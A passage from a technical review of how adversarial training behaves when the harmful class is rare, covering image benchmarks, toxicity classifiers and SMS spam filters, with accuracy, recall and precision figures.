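One response to class imbalance is to give each rare example more weight in the loss. Wang and colleagues tested this on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the closest of their experiments to spam filtering. One pair had 5,000 cat images and 50 horse images. With equal weights, the adversarially trained network labelled every image a cat, so it scored 100% on cats and 0% on horses, with or without an attack.

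When each horse was weighted 150 times as heavily as each cat, accuracy on both classes was about 60% on clean images and about 50% on attacked images. Averaged over the two classes, clean accuracy had risen from 50% to 60%, but attacked accuracy was still 50%, no better than chance. Reweighting had mostly reduced errors on horses by adding errors on cats. In ordinary training, heavier weights improved accuracy on horses and reduced accuracy on cats only slightly. Three other pairs of classes gave similar results.

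Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each network separates the classes. Earlier work they cite found that if a network can separate its training examples completely, long training leads to nearly the same boundary whatever the class weights. Plots of the networks' internal features showed cats and horses well apart after ordinary training but mixed together after adversarial training. Moving the boundary through a mixed region corrects the predictions for some horses but misclassifies many cats.

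They also derive this effect for two normally distributed classes. In the notation of the one-score model, giving each spam message a weight of $\rho$ changes the ordinary threshold to

$$t = \frac{s^2(L-\ln\rho)}{2m}.$$

When the classes are closer together, $m$ is smaller and the same weight moves the threshold further. At 10% spam, a weight of nine cancels the imbalance and brings the threshold to zero. After ordinary training, this lowers the threshold from 1.10 and raises the false-positive rate from 1.8% to 16%. After two-sided adversarial training, it lowers the threshold from 2.20 and raises the rate from 0.07%, also to 16%. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a large enough imbalance, reweighting harms the common class more when the classes are less separable. Their formula contains an extra factor equal to the number of features because of an error in calculating the spread of a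 sum. With the error corrected, the result keeps the same direction but requires a larger imbalance.

Reweighting worked much better at moderate imbalance. On the stepped set with a ratio of 10, it raised attacked accuracy from 14.2% to 42.2% on the rare classes and from 37.0% to 41.3% overall. At a ratio of 100, it raised attacked accuracy on the rare classes only from 1.6% to 10.3%, and overall attacked accuracy fell from 30.4% to 25.6%. The failure at a ratio of 100 therefore depends on either the extreme imbalance or the rare classes having only 50 images each.

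Wang and colleagues added a separation term to the loss to make reweighting more useful. The term rewards the network for giving adversarial examples similar internal features if they belong to the same class and dissimilar ones if they don't. Wang and colleagues also delayed reweighting until the last 40 of 200 passes through the data, so that the network could learn separable features first. The table compares training with and without the separation term, both with delayed reweighting, on the stepped set with a ratio of 100.

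| Loss function | Rare clean, without term | Rare clean, with term | Rare attacked, without term | Rare attacked, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 22.9% | 40.2% | 3.4% | 11.7% |
| Focal (more weight on hard examples) | 21.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 15.9% |
| LDAM (wider margins for rare classes) | 50.7% | 52.7% | 16.3% | 18.9% |

Overall accuracy under attack rose slightly with all three losses, so the rare classes did not gain simply at the expense of the others. The term added little to LDAM, probably because LDAM already pushes the classes apart. On photographs of house numbers with a class ratio of 10, adding it to LDAM lowered accuracy under attack on the rare classes by about half a percentage point.

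### When ordinary training resists attacks better

Adversarial training is counterproductive under attack only if the ordinarily trained network does better than the adversarially trained one on attacked images of the rare class. A larger gap between classes is not enough. Cho and colleagues have a theorem that predicts this advantage for ordinary training when there are two normally distributed classes, and they looked for it in a simulation and then in photographs.

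The simulation used two features with means of $\pm1$ and unit variance, and an attack that shifts each feature by up to 0.5. It compared ordinary and adversarial training at imbalance ratios of 1, 2 and 5. The paper's formulas give the following accuracies for the rare class.

| Imbalance ratio | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
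| 1 | 92% | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 68% | 59% |
| 5 | 80% | 61% | 55% | 33% |

In the simulated classifiers, accuracy also fell as the ratio rose, and adversarial training again did worse under attack. At a ratio of 5, adversarial training lowers the rare class's accuracy under attack by 22 points. Overall accuracy under attack still rises from 84% to 86% if the test data have the same class mix as the training data, but it would fall from 73% to 65% on a test set with classes of equal size.

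Cho and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 at class ratios of 20, 25, 50 and 100 and attacked them with projected gradient descent limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual strength. Over all classes together, the adversarially trained network was clearly more robust, and the ordinarily trained one performed very poorly. On the rarest classes, however, the ordinarily trained network was more accurate under attack.

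This is the most direct evidence from images that adversarial training can be counterproductive for rare classes. The result also differs from the simulation, because adversarial training improved overall accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's test set, where all classes are the same size. Moving thresholds, as in the simulation, could not have done that, so the networks must also have learned features that are harder to attack, which helped the common classes.

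The size of the reversal is uncertain because Cho and colleagues show it in bar charts without exact figures. They also used only projected gradient descent, which can overestimate robustness. Wu and colleagues showed that multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes none of its predictions but can weaken this attack. If the ordinary network's scores were unusually large, it could have looked more robust on rare classes than it was. The scale of the scores does not affect AutoAttack, so repeating the comparison with it would help show whether this happened.

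### Attack strength and the class ratio

At the usual attack strength of 8/255, adversarial training can hardly score below ordinary training, which already scores about zero. Wu and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network, larger than ResNet-18, at a class ratio of 50. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent was 0.00%, so it failed on every class. In a separate test by Cho and colleagues at the same strength and ratio, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 1.0% on the rarest class, which is a negligible advantage.

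Without an attack, ordinary training does far better than adversarial training on rare classes, as the frog and truck results show. It still does better under a weak attack, but at 8/255 both methods fail almost completely. The harm from adversarial training is therefore most likely to show up under the weakest attacks, which are also the easiest for an evader to carry out.

The strength of the attack used in training matters too. Cho and colleagues trained at 8/255 in their main experiments. If they did the same here, the network was trained against an attack four times as strong as the test attack. According to their formulas, at a class ratio of 5 and a test attack of 0.125, ordinary training gives 75% attacked accuracy on the rare class, training against an attack of 0.125 gives 72%, and training against one of 0.5 gives 54%. Training with a smaller perturbation might therefore remove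 most of the harm.

The CIFAR-10 comparison starts at a class ratio of 20, so it cannot test the prediction that even a mild skew causes a reversal. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, overall clean accuracy after adversarial training fell steadily from 79.5% to 56.7% as the ratio rose from 10 to 100, and overall accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 35.5% to 26.0%.

### What self-distillation gained

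To counter the imbalance, Cho and colleagues first build a balanced training set from the skewed one by repeating images of rare classes and leaving out many images of common ones. They adversarially train a teacher network on this set. They then train the final network on all the skewed data and penalise it when its output on an adversarial image differs from the teacher's output on the unchanged image. The rest of the final network's loss is a balanced softmax loss, which corrects for class sizes.

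The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50, with training and test attacks of 8/255. RoBal is Wu and colleagues' own method, which combines wider margins for rare classes with adjusted thresholds.

| Adversarial training method | Clean, all classes | Attacked, all classes | Clean, rarest class | Attacked, rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7% | 29.3% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| Also perturbing the network's parameters | 51.7% | 32.4% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
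| Balanced softmax | 68.4% | 35.9% | 63.2% | 22.0% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 35.3% | 70.4% | 33.1% |
| Self-distillation | 70.8% | 38.9% | 73.8% | 36.9% |

Perturbing the parameters as well as the images raised overall accuracy under attack by three points over standard adversarial training, but accuracy on the rarest class fell almost to zero. Someone who compared only overall accuracy under attack would still choose this method.

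Self-distillation raised accuracy under attack on the rarest class from 1.0% to 36.9%, but the balanced softmax accounts for 21 of those 36 points. Cho and colleagues report a gain of 20.3 points over earlier methods, comparing the networks at the end of training, when RoBal had fallen to 15.9%. With each network taken at its best point in training, as in the table, self-distillation leads RoBal by only 3.8 points.

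On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, standard adversarial training at a ratio of 10 gave 7.7% attacked accuracy on the ten rarest classes. The teacher, trained on a balanced set made from the same images, reached 14.1%. The balanced set contained no new photographs of rare classes, so the improvement came from changing the proportions. Overall attacked accuracy fell from 17.3% to 14.9%, probably because the balanced set left out so many images of common classes.

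Rebalancing probably helps less when a class has very few images. At a ratio of 50, the rarest class has 10 training images in CIFAR-100 and 100 in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, self-distillation reached only 5.2% accuracy under attack on the ten rarest classes, one point more than the next best method. The scarcity of examples probably explains part of this low accuracy, though distinguishing 100 classes is also harder than distinguishing ten.

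### From photographs to text filters

The biggest difference from spam filtering is that these experiments change images of every class, in both training and testing, whereas spammers change only spam. In the one-score model, preparing for changes to both classes lowered recall under attack far more than preparing for changes to spam alone. The image results therefore probably exaggerate the harm to a filter trained only on rewritten spam. They are more relevant to embedding perturbation that covers both classes.

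The number of classes seems to matter less. The cat and horse experiment had only two classes but produced the same collapse as training on CIFAR-10, where the rare class is one of ten.

The effect of text being discrete is harder to predict. An image attacker can adjust every pixel slightly, which is enough to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Many text attacks do less damage. The most damaging one that Rusert and colleagues tested still left an offensive-language classifier with 23% recall. An ordinary text classifier therefore often has some recall left to lose under attack, so a reversal like the one at 2/255 could occur in practice. But searches for adversarial text often find weak examples, and training on them should raise the threshold less.

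Text filters also tend to have advantages over these image networks. Wang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues trained their networks from random parameters, so a network had only 50 images from which to learn what a frog looks like. Many text classifiers are pretrained language models that need only further training. A large email provider can also have plenty of spam to learn from even when the imbalance ratio is high, such as 10,000 spam messages in a million at a ratio of 99. Both advantages should help separate the classes, and in the two-class models better separation greatly reduces the harm from adversarial training.

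These image studies judge success mainly by accuracy on test sets with equal classes, which makes false alarms seem less serious than they can be in practice. With horses weighted 150 to 1, the adversarially trained network still mislabelled about 40% of unchanged cats as horses. A mail filter that flagged 40% of legitimate messages would be useless, even though the same error rate counts as balanced performance on CIFAR-10.

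## Text experiments on skewed data

Unlike the image experiments, most text studies use datasets in which toxic comments were rare from the start. This makes it harder to separate the effect of rarity from that of other differences between the datasets.

### Jigsaw and ToxiGen

The closest comparison comes from Furniturewala and Zubiaga, who adversarially trained BERT and RoBERTa on a skewed dataset and a balanced one. The skewed dataset, Jigsaw, contains online comments, and 7.9% of those in the test set are toxic. The balanced dataset, ToxiGen, contains statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. About half of these statements are toxic.

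The two-sided attack finds a shift in a text's embeddings that raises the loss, then swaps in real words that approximate that shift. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the defences on the altered texts that had fooled each original classifier, so the original classifiers score about zero on them.

The experiments compared two forms of adversarial training, embedding perturbation and text augmentation, each lasting ten passes through the data. A third defence, which needed no training, switched off two of the network's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean text, then accuracy under attack, both in per cent.

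| Classifier and dataset | Ordinary | Augmentation | Embedding perturbation | Two heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 88.7 / 65.8 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 94.7 / 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 81.4 / 29.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 86.5 / 58.9 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 85.5 / 29.8 |

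On ToxiGen, both forms of adversarial training improved accuracy under attack without reducing clean accuracy. On Jigsaw, augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Both models then scored below the 92.1% accuracy of a classifier that never flags anything.

The table shows each network after its best pass through the data, which makes embedding perturbation look harmless on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 42.7% after the third pass to 10.9% after the fourth, and RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after the first to 12.4% after the second. Neither came close to its earlier peak again. Clean accuracy on Jigsaw remained between 93% and 95% during the collapse and the training loss kept falling, so an engineer watching only those two numbers would have missed it. On ToxiGen, BERT's accuracy under attack stayed between 31% and 35%, while RoBERTa's improved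 from 23% to 39%.

### Mostly false alarms

The two-class models and the image experiments predict that adversarial training makes a classifier miss more of the rare class. The Jigsaw classifiers mostly made the opposite error, labeling examples of the common class as the rare one. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that adversarial training fails when the positive class is rare.

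After augmentation, BERT misclassified about 833 of the 7,400 unchanged test comments. Only 583 of the comments are toxic, so at least 250 of the errors were harmless comments flagged as toxic. The original BERT probably flagged about 140 harmless comments, given the 2% false-positive rate estimated earlier. RoBERTa produced at least 634 false alarms after augmentation, whereas the original network made only about 411 errors in total. In the one-score model, two-sided adversarial training on rare positives raises the threshold and reduces false alarms, so a higher threshold cannot explain the drop in clean accuracy here.

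The attacked accuracies are also a poor measure of how well the classifiers detect toxic comments. A classifier that never flagged anything would score at least 88% on the 5,026 altered comments that fooled BERT and at least 76% on the 2,415 that fooled RoBERTa. No defence matched these scores on either pool. The baseline is lower on ToxiGen, where about 45% of the altered texts that fooled RoBERTa were toxic, so never flagging would score about 55%, compared with 58.9% for augmentation.

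Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, comes close to this baseline. Its categories of harm don't cover ordinary rudeness, and it detects only about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments. Yet it correctly labelled 88.3% of the Jigsaw comments altered to fool BERT. That figure may include alterations that failed to fool BERT, so the comparison with the defences is rough.

Embedding perturbation also collapsed mainly because false alarms returned. The published percentages match test samples of 503 altered comments for BERT and 242 for RoBERTa. If these samples have the same class mix as the full pools, each contains at most about 58 toxic comments. BERT's correct answers fell from 215 to 55, and RoBERTa's from 167 to 30. Therefore, at least 100 of BERT's 160 lost answers and about 80 of RoBERTa's 137 were on harmless comments. Recall of altered toxic comments could have fallen, stayed the same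 or risen.

The researchers also tested all the defences on altered texts made to fool the original networks. Such texts often fail to fool a different network. Between 2% and 15% of them fooled Llama Guard 2, depending on the dataset and the targeted network. A second BERT classifier with ordinary training might therefore also classify many of them correctly, but the comparison doesn't include one. Making new texts to fool each adversarially trained network would have been a harder test.

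### One attention head or a rare class

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between the datasets to the networks' reliance on a single attention head, not to class imbalance. On Jigsaw, switching off one head corrected about half of BERT's errors on altered comments and 70% of RoBERTa's. On ToxiGen, switching off the most influential head corrected only about 24% of each network's errors. They argue that on Jigsaw the gradients used in embedding perturbation run mostly through that one head, so training makes the network depend on it more and more until robustness collapses. On ToxiGen, the weakness is spread across many heads, which keeps training stable.

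Heads the researchers identified on half of the altered texts worked about as well on the other half. But they didn't repeat embedding perturbation with the suspect head switched off, which would have tested the explanation directly. The vulnerable head may also depend on how the classifier was trained. The 2025 version of the paper used a BERT classifier trained on 160,000 Jigsaw comments and found two different vulnerable heads, both near the network's input.

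Their experiment on class imbalance varied the toxic share of the test set from 10% to 90% and measured the effect of switching off two heads. The networks stayed the same, so the results don't show how the training ratio affects adversarial training. They do show which class benefits, because accuracy on a mixed test set is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two classes. Extending the Jigsaw trends to all-toxic and all-harmless test sets gives the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

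| Jigsaw comments | BERT, two heads off | RoBERTa, two heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, toxic | −21 | −41 |
| Unchanged, harmless | +1 | +2 |
| Altered, toxic | 0 | 0 |
| Altered, harmless | +74 | +97 |

Without these heads, the classifiers flag fewer comments of every kind. For BERT, recall of unchanged toxic comments would fall from about 59% to 38%, and recall of altered ones wouldn't improve. Overall clean accuracy would barely change because few test comments are toxic. The defence with the highest attacked accuracy on Jigsaw therefore makes the classifier worse at catching toxic comments.

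The class mix of the altered texts also exaggerates the difference between the datasets. On the texts as collected, switching off two heads raised BERT's accuracy under attack by 37 points more on Jigsaw than on ToxiGen, and RoBERTa's by 43 points more. When half of the altered texts in each dataset were toxic, these differences shrank to 12 points for BERT and 16 for RoBERTa.

Class imbalance and reliance on one head could both be part of the explanation. A network trained on few toxic comments might learn a narrow signal for toxicity and send it through a single head. However, in both BERT and RoBERTa, the most vulnerable head was the same on Jigsaw as on ToxiGen, which suggests that pretraining accounts for some of these heads' importance.

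The wording of the texts could also be responsible. GPT-3 generated the ToxiGen statements under a procedure designed to make existing detectors fail, and the toxic ones express prejudice without obvious insults. Toxic Jigsaw comments often contain an insult such as "imbeciles", so a network can recognise many of them from one word, whereas recognising implied prejudice depends on the whole sentence. This difference might concentrate a network's weakness in one head even if both datasets had balanced classes.

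Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe a stratified sample of 50,000 texts but don't state its class ratio, so it is unclear how skewed the training data were. Stratified samples normally keep the proportions of the source, which would make about 8% of the Jigsaw training comments toxic. BERT's low recall and small number of false alarms are consistent with that ratio. It is also unknown how many of the altered comments added in augmentation were toxic. If many were, that could explain why the classifiers began to flag more harmless comments.

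The Jigsaw results show that adversarial training can greatly increase false alarms on a skewed dataset. They do not establish that class imbalance made the training counterproductive, because with only one skewed and one balanced dataset, the increase has several possible causes.

### Recall when only toxic text changes

Attacks that alter only toxic comments are closer to what a real filter faces. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) presents ToxicTrap, an attack that changes toxic texts until a classifier labels them harmless. It uses a greedy search to replace the most influential words with synonyms, or with versions containing typing errors or lookalike letters.

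The ToxicTrap study trained one classifier on 1.48 million Jigsaw comments, of which 4.8% were toxic, and another on 20,000 tweets, of which 83% were offensive or hateful. The tweets came from a search for words common in hate speech, so the positive class is the majority. Adversarial training added ToxicTrap's altered texts to the training data. The study then ran a new attack against the retrained classifiers, a stricter test than reusing old adversarial examples.

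| | Jigsaw comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of training data | 4.8% | 83% |
| Recall of unchanged toxic texts, ordinary training | 59.8% | 96.6% |
| Attack success, ordinary training | 99.3% | 72.2% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 60.3% | 11.2% |

The attack targets only toxic texts that the classifier catches, so recall under attack equals recall on unchanged toxic texts multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. On Jigsaw, recall under attack was about 0.4% after ordinary training and at least 25% after adversarial training. The lower bound uses the adversarially trained classifier's average recall over the two classes, which was 81.1%. Since recall on harmless comments cannot exceed 100%, recall on unchanged toxic comments was at least 62%. On the tweets, recall under attack rose from 27% to about 86%, assuming that the retrained classifier still caught 97%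 of unchanged toxic tweets.

This is the clearest text result against the idea that rarity alone reverses the benefit of adversarial training. The one-score model predicts harm when the ordinary classifier's clean and attacked recall add up to less than 100%. On Jigsaw they add up to 60%, yet attacked recall rose. But the model's rule assumes that adversarial examples replace the originals, whereas Bespalov and colleagues kept the originals and so also increased the amount of toxic text. They did not run a control with plain duplicates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

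Adversarial training worked less well on Jigsaw than on the tweets, where toxic text was the majority. Common classes were also harder to attack than rare ones in the image experiments. But the two text classifiers used different pretrained networks, and the tweet classifier had a separate class for hateful tweets. Tweets are also much shorter than Jigsaw comments, so an attack has fewer words to choose from.

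In a second experiment, adversarial training may have harmed rare classes. Bespalov and colleagues trained the tweet classifier on texts altered by five attacks other than ToxicTrap. This cut ToxicTrap's success rate to 6.1%, but average recall on unaltered tweets fell from 71.0% to 64.1%. The average weights the three classes equally, although 78% of the training tweets were offensive, 17% harmless and 6% hateful. It doesn't show which class lost the most.

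### Ranking, precision and the threshold

In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) tested whether adversarial training improved the ranking of comments, using two datasets with different shares of toxic text. They assumed that an attacker cannot see the classifier's scores. They compiled a list of 50,000 words associated with toxicity, then disguised those words with scrambled letters, lookalike characters or misspellings. They also diluted the toxic part of a comment by repeating its harmless phrases at the end. They made the same kinds of changes to the training and test texts.

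The table shows their results for BERT. F1 combines precision and recall in a single score, which is high only when both are high.

| Dataset | Toxic share | Attacked recall, ordinary | Attacked recall, adversarial | Clean F1, ordinary | Clean F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 9.5% | 60.4% | 76.5% | 0.685 | 0.653 |
| OffensEval tweets | 33% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 0.730 | 0.685 |

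Adversarial training raised recall on attacked text in both datasets but made results on unchanged text somewhat worse. Jigsaw, the more skewed dataset, had the larger gain and the smaller loss. Four other classifiers also had higher recall on attacked text in both datasets. But Jigsaw's larger gain depended on the attack. When Kurita and colleagues trained and tested BERT on disguised words alone, recall on attacked text rose by 9 points on Jigsaw and 22 on the OffensEval tweets.

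The two datasets also differ greatly in size. Jigsaw had 159,000 training comments, roughly 15,000 of them toxic, while OffensEval had about 13,000 tweets, roughly 4,400 of them toxic. Jigsaw's toxic class made up a smaller share of its dataset but had more than three times as many examples. Comparing the two datasets therefore cannot isolate the effect of the class ratio.

Some of the improvement in recall on Jigsaw came with a loss of precision. BERT's precision on altered Jigsaw comments, calculated from the published F1 and recall, fell from about 59% to 51%. Lowering the threshold could have had a similar effect. But BERT also became better at ranking altered texts. The probability that it scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose from 0.901 to 0.940 on Jigsaw and from 0.734 to 0.769 on OffensEval. Moving a threshold cannot change this probability, so adversarial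 training must have improved the scores themselves.

After training each classifier, Kurita and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the training data. In the two-feature model, resetting the threshold turned an apparent loss of recall into a gain. Their procedure may have avoided some of the harm a fixed threshold would have caused when toxic comments were rare.

On unchanged Jigsaw comments, BERT's recall fell only from 91.4% to 90.4%, so its lower F1 came mainly from false alarms. The published table for OffensEval lists a recall of 73.9% as an 11.4% fall from 72.1%, which is impossible because 73.9% is higher. The lower F1 on the tweets could therefore come from missed offensive tweets, false alarms or both.

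### When altered text becomes a sign of toxicity

*TaeBench* tested classifiers on altered harmless comments as well as altered toxic ones, so it provides good evidence that a filter trained only on altered toxic text can learn to treat alteration itself as a sign of toxicity. The researchers added about 198,000 altered toxic texts to the 1.48 million Jigsaw training comments. If 4.8% of the original comments were toxic, as Bespalov and colleagues' count implies, this raised the toxic share to about 16%.

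The developers also had 1,510 altered harmless comments for training. In one version they added each comment once, and in another they repeated the comments until there were as many as the toxic ones. The table gives error rates on altered texts.

| Training data | DistilBERT, toxic missed | DistilBERT, harmless flagged | detoxify, toxic missed | detoxify, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
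| Jigsaw only | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Plus altered toxic texts | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Plus altered harmless texts, once | 12.7% | 65.5% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Plus altered harmless texts, repeated | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on altered toxic texts greatly reduced the number of toxic texts missed, but DistilBERT then flagged three quarters of the altered harmless comments. The percentages for detoxify fit a test set of only 126 altered harmless texts, which means its false alarms rose from 2 to 29. They also suggest that the two classifiers were tested on different harmless texts, so their false-alarm rates are not comparable.

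Repeating the altered harmless comments removed most of the extra false alarms. By the same estimate, it lowered the toxic share of the training data only from 16% to 14%, which seems too small to explain the improvement. The class mix of the altered texts probably mattered more than the overall class ratio.

The extra false alarms occurred mostly in altered text. On ordinary Jigsaw comments, F1 averaged over the two classes fell by about one point for both classifiers. The altered harmless comments were unusually difficult because the developers kept only those that had fooled a toxicity classifier. Ordinary typing errors would presumably cause far fewer false alarms.

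Altered harmless comments take a long time to produce when toxic text is rare. One set of twenty attacks on Jigsaw took about 30 hours for the toxic comments and 406 hours for the harmless ones. The harmless comments were far more numerous, and the developers found it harder to make a classifier flag them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's attack, by contrast, produced thousands of altered harmless comments from a test set of 7,400. The class mix of a collection of adversarial examples therefore depends on both the attack and the original data.

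### The missing experiment on training ratios

No published text experiment appears to apply adversarial training at different class ratios in the training data while keeping everything else the same. The studies above compare datasets that differ in size, style and difficulty, or change only the test set. Salman and Islam also leave the training data unchanged when they recalculate their SMS filter's precision for lower shares of spam.

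*SWE2* (2024), a paper on a hate speech detector, comes closest to testing how class imbalance affects adversarial training of text classifiers. Its developers removed legitimate messages from their dataset to reduce the ratio of legitimate to hateful messages from 5:1 to 1:1, and F1 averaged over the two classes stayed about the same. But they didn't use adversarial training in this comparison, and they adjusted the class weights for each ratio, which may have offset the effect of imbalance. A ratio of 5:1 is also mild compared with about 20:1 in the largest Jigsaw dataset.

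Rare classes can be easier to attack in text, as they are in images. *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification* (2021) examines classifiers that choose from thousands of labels for encyclopedia articles and products. In ordinary classifiers, rare labels were more vulnerable than common ones, even though the attacks targeted only texts the classifier had labelled correctly. Giving rare labels more weight in the loss made them more robust. These results don't show how adversarial training would affect rare labels.

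ToxiGen would be a good dataset for the missing experiment, because it has about 125,000 statements in each class. A researcher could train classifiers on the same 10,000 toxic statements with 10,000, 30,000 or 90,000 harmless ones. Repeating the series with 1,000 toxic statements and proportionally fewer harmless ones would show whether having few toxic examples matters apart from the class ratio. At each ratio, the researcher would need to compare ordinary training, training with duplicated toxic statements and adversarial training, generating new attacks against each classifier and measuring recall at the same false-positive rate.

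## Tests of filters in use and at realistic rates of spam

A filter trained on plenty of spam may be used on traffic in which spam is rare. Tests on balanced data don't show how much precision the filter loses there, and they seldom include the filters that people have on their phones. Salman and Islam tested phone filters on ordinary and altered text messages. They also adversarially trained a filter of their own and calculated how precise it would be at lower rates of spam.

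### SMS filters on ordinary messages

The tests covered three messaging apps with built-in spam filters, three online services that score text for spam, and open models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Salman and Islam sent messages to the apps from a new SIM card with no sending history, so the filters had to classify the messages by their text instead of the sender's reputation. About half of the test messages were spam.

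| Filter | Type | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | App | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | App | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | App | 72.6% | 7.9% |
| Plino | Online service | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | Online service | 31.3% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter | Online service | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Most accurate open model | Open model | 90.6% | 0.6% |
| Salman and Islam's BERT | Own model | 98.9% | 0.3% |

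The online services did worst, perhaps because their developers built them for email and general text. Plino caught most of the spam but also flagged almost two thirds of legitimate messages. The open models mostly missed promotions, which can closely resemble the marketing customers have agreed to receive.

BERT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on other messages from the same collection as the test set. However, it caught 910 of 913 fraudulent messages from a separate 2024 collection, so its high recall does not depend entirely on familiar data. The 2024 collection has no legitimate messages, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

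### The same filters under attack

Salman and Islam then altered spam messages with visible edits to letters, spacing or words, and with encoding changes that readers cannot see. They first checked whether the encoding changes survived delivery. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact on both an Android phone and an iPhone. A trick that reverses the order in which text is displayed did not survive, so the table omits it. The table shows recall in per cent, with a range for the six kinds of visible edit.

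| Filter | Unchanged spam | Visible edits | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6 | 47.3–72.5 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield | 78.5 | 51.4–69.8 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS | 79.3 | 54.8–72.2 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Most accurate open model | 96.4 | 51.0–94.4 | 88.3 | 36.0 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 99.0 | 94.1–97.2 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| BERT, trained on two attack types | 99.7 | 96.4–99.5 | 98.7 | 79.7 |
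| BERT, trained on all attack types | 97.9 | 98.7–99.7 | 94.6 | 99.5 |

Every kind of alteration reduced the apps' recall, and changes to the encoding reduced it to less than half. Ordinary BERT withstood all of them except look-alike letters, which got past it more than half the time.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between rows. According to the paper, the attacked messages were 300 spam messages chosen at random from the test set. But one open model caught 68% of the spam in the test set and 99.7% of the spam in the sample, and that gap is far too large to be chance. Some of the percentages published for groups of filters are also impossible with 300 messages but fit a sample of 392.

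### What adversarial training changed

Salman and Islam trained BERT adversarially by altering 10% of the spam messages, adding the altered versions to the training data and retraining the model. When they used all the attack types, recall on look-alike letters rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. Recall on visible edits rose by only two to five points, because the ordinary model already caught nearly all of those messages. Recall on invisible characters stayed at about 95%.

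They also trained a version on just two attack types, inserted letters and invisible characters, to see whether the protection would transfer to the others. They conclude that it transfers almost completely to other visible edits but much less well to look-alike letters. The evidence for near-complete transfer is thin because ordinary BERT already handled visible edits well, leaving little to improve. On look-alike letters, the limited version reached 79.7%, about 20 points below the version trained on every attack. It still achieved two thirds of that version's improvement, although its adversarial examples contained no look-alike letters.

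Salman and Islam tested the retrained models on altered messages they had generated earlier. An attacker who kept adjusting messages against the retrained models would probably evade them more often.

The paper gives contradictory accounts of where the spam for adversarial training came from. According to the methods section, it was a 10% sample of the test set's spam. According to the results section, it was a 10% sample of the training set's spam, and no training example came from the messages used to measure robustness. If the methods section is right, the training data would have included altered copies of about one in ten of the evaluation messages. This overlap could not explain the main result, because even if BERT had memorised all of those messages, it would have had to catch 99.4% of the rest to reach 99.5% overall.

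Adversarial training slightly reduced BERT's recall on unchanged messages, from 98.94% to 98.66%, and raised its false-positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%. With 5,000 test messages in each class, BERT missed 67 spam messages instead of 53 and flagged 41 legitimate ones instead of 15. The difference in missed spam could be due to chance, but the increase in false alarms is too large to be explained that way. However, Salman and Islam report only one training run of each kind, so the increase might be somewhat different in another run.

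The extra spam may account for some of the false alarms. Spam made up 37% of the original training data, and its share rose to about 53% if each of the nine attack types produced one altered copy of every selected message. That increase alone could have lowered the threshold, as in the one-score model, and the experiment had no control with plain duplicates. It also had no altered legitimate messages, so BERT might have learned to treat alteration itself as a sign of spam, as the toxicity classifiers in *TaeBench* did.

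### Precision when spam is rare

An increase in the false-positive rate of half a percentage point matters little when half of all messages are spam. It matters much more when almost all of them are legitimate. With recall $R$, false-positive rate $F$ and a share $\pi$ of spam in the traffic,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam. Ordinary BERT catches 0.9894 of spam and wrongly flags 0.0030 of legitimate messages, so at 1% spam its precision is 0.9894 × 0.01 / (0.9894 × 0.01 + 0.0030 × 0.99), or 77%. Salman and Islam calculated the adversarially trained model's precision at spam rates down to 5%. The other figures in the table follow from the same formula.

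| Share of spam | Precision, ordinary BERT | Precision, adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 76.9% | 54.9% |

When 1% of messages are spam, nearly half of the messages that the adversarially trained filter flags are legitimate. If its false-positive rate had risen to 1% with recall unchanged, that share would be 50%.

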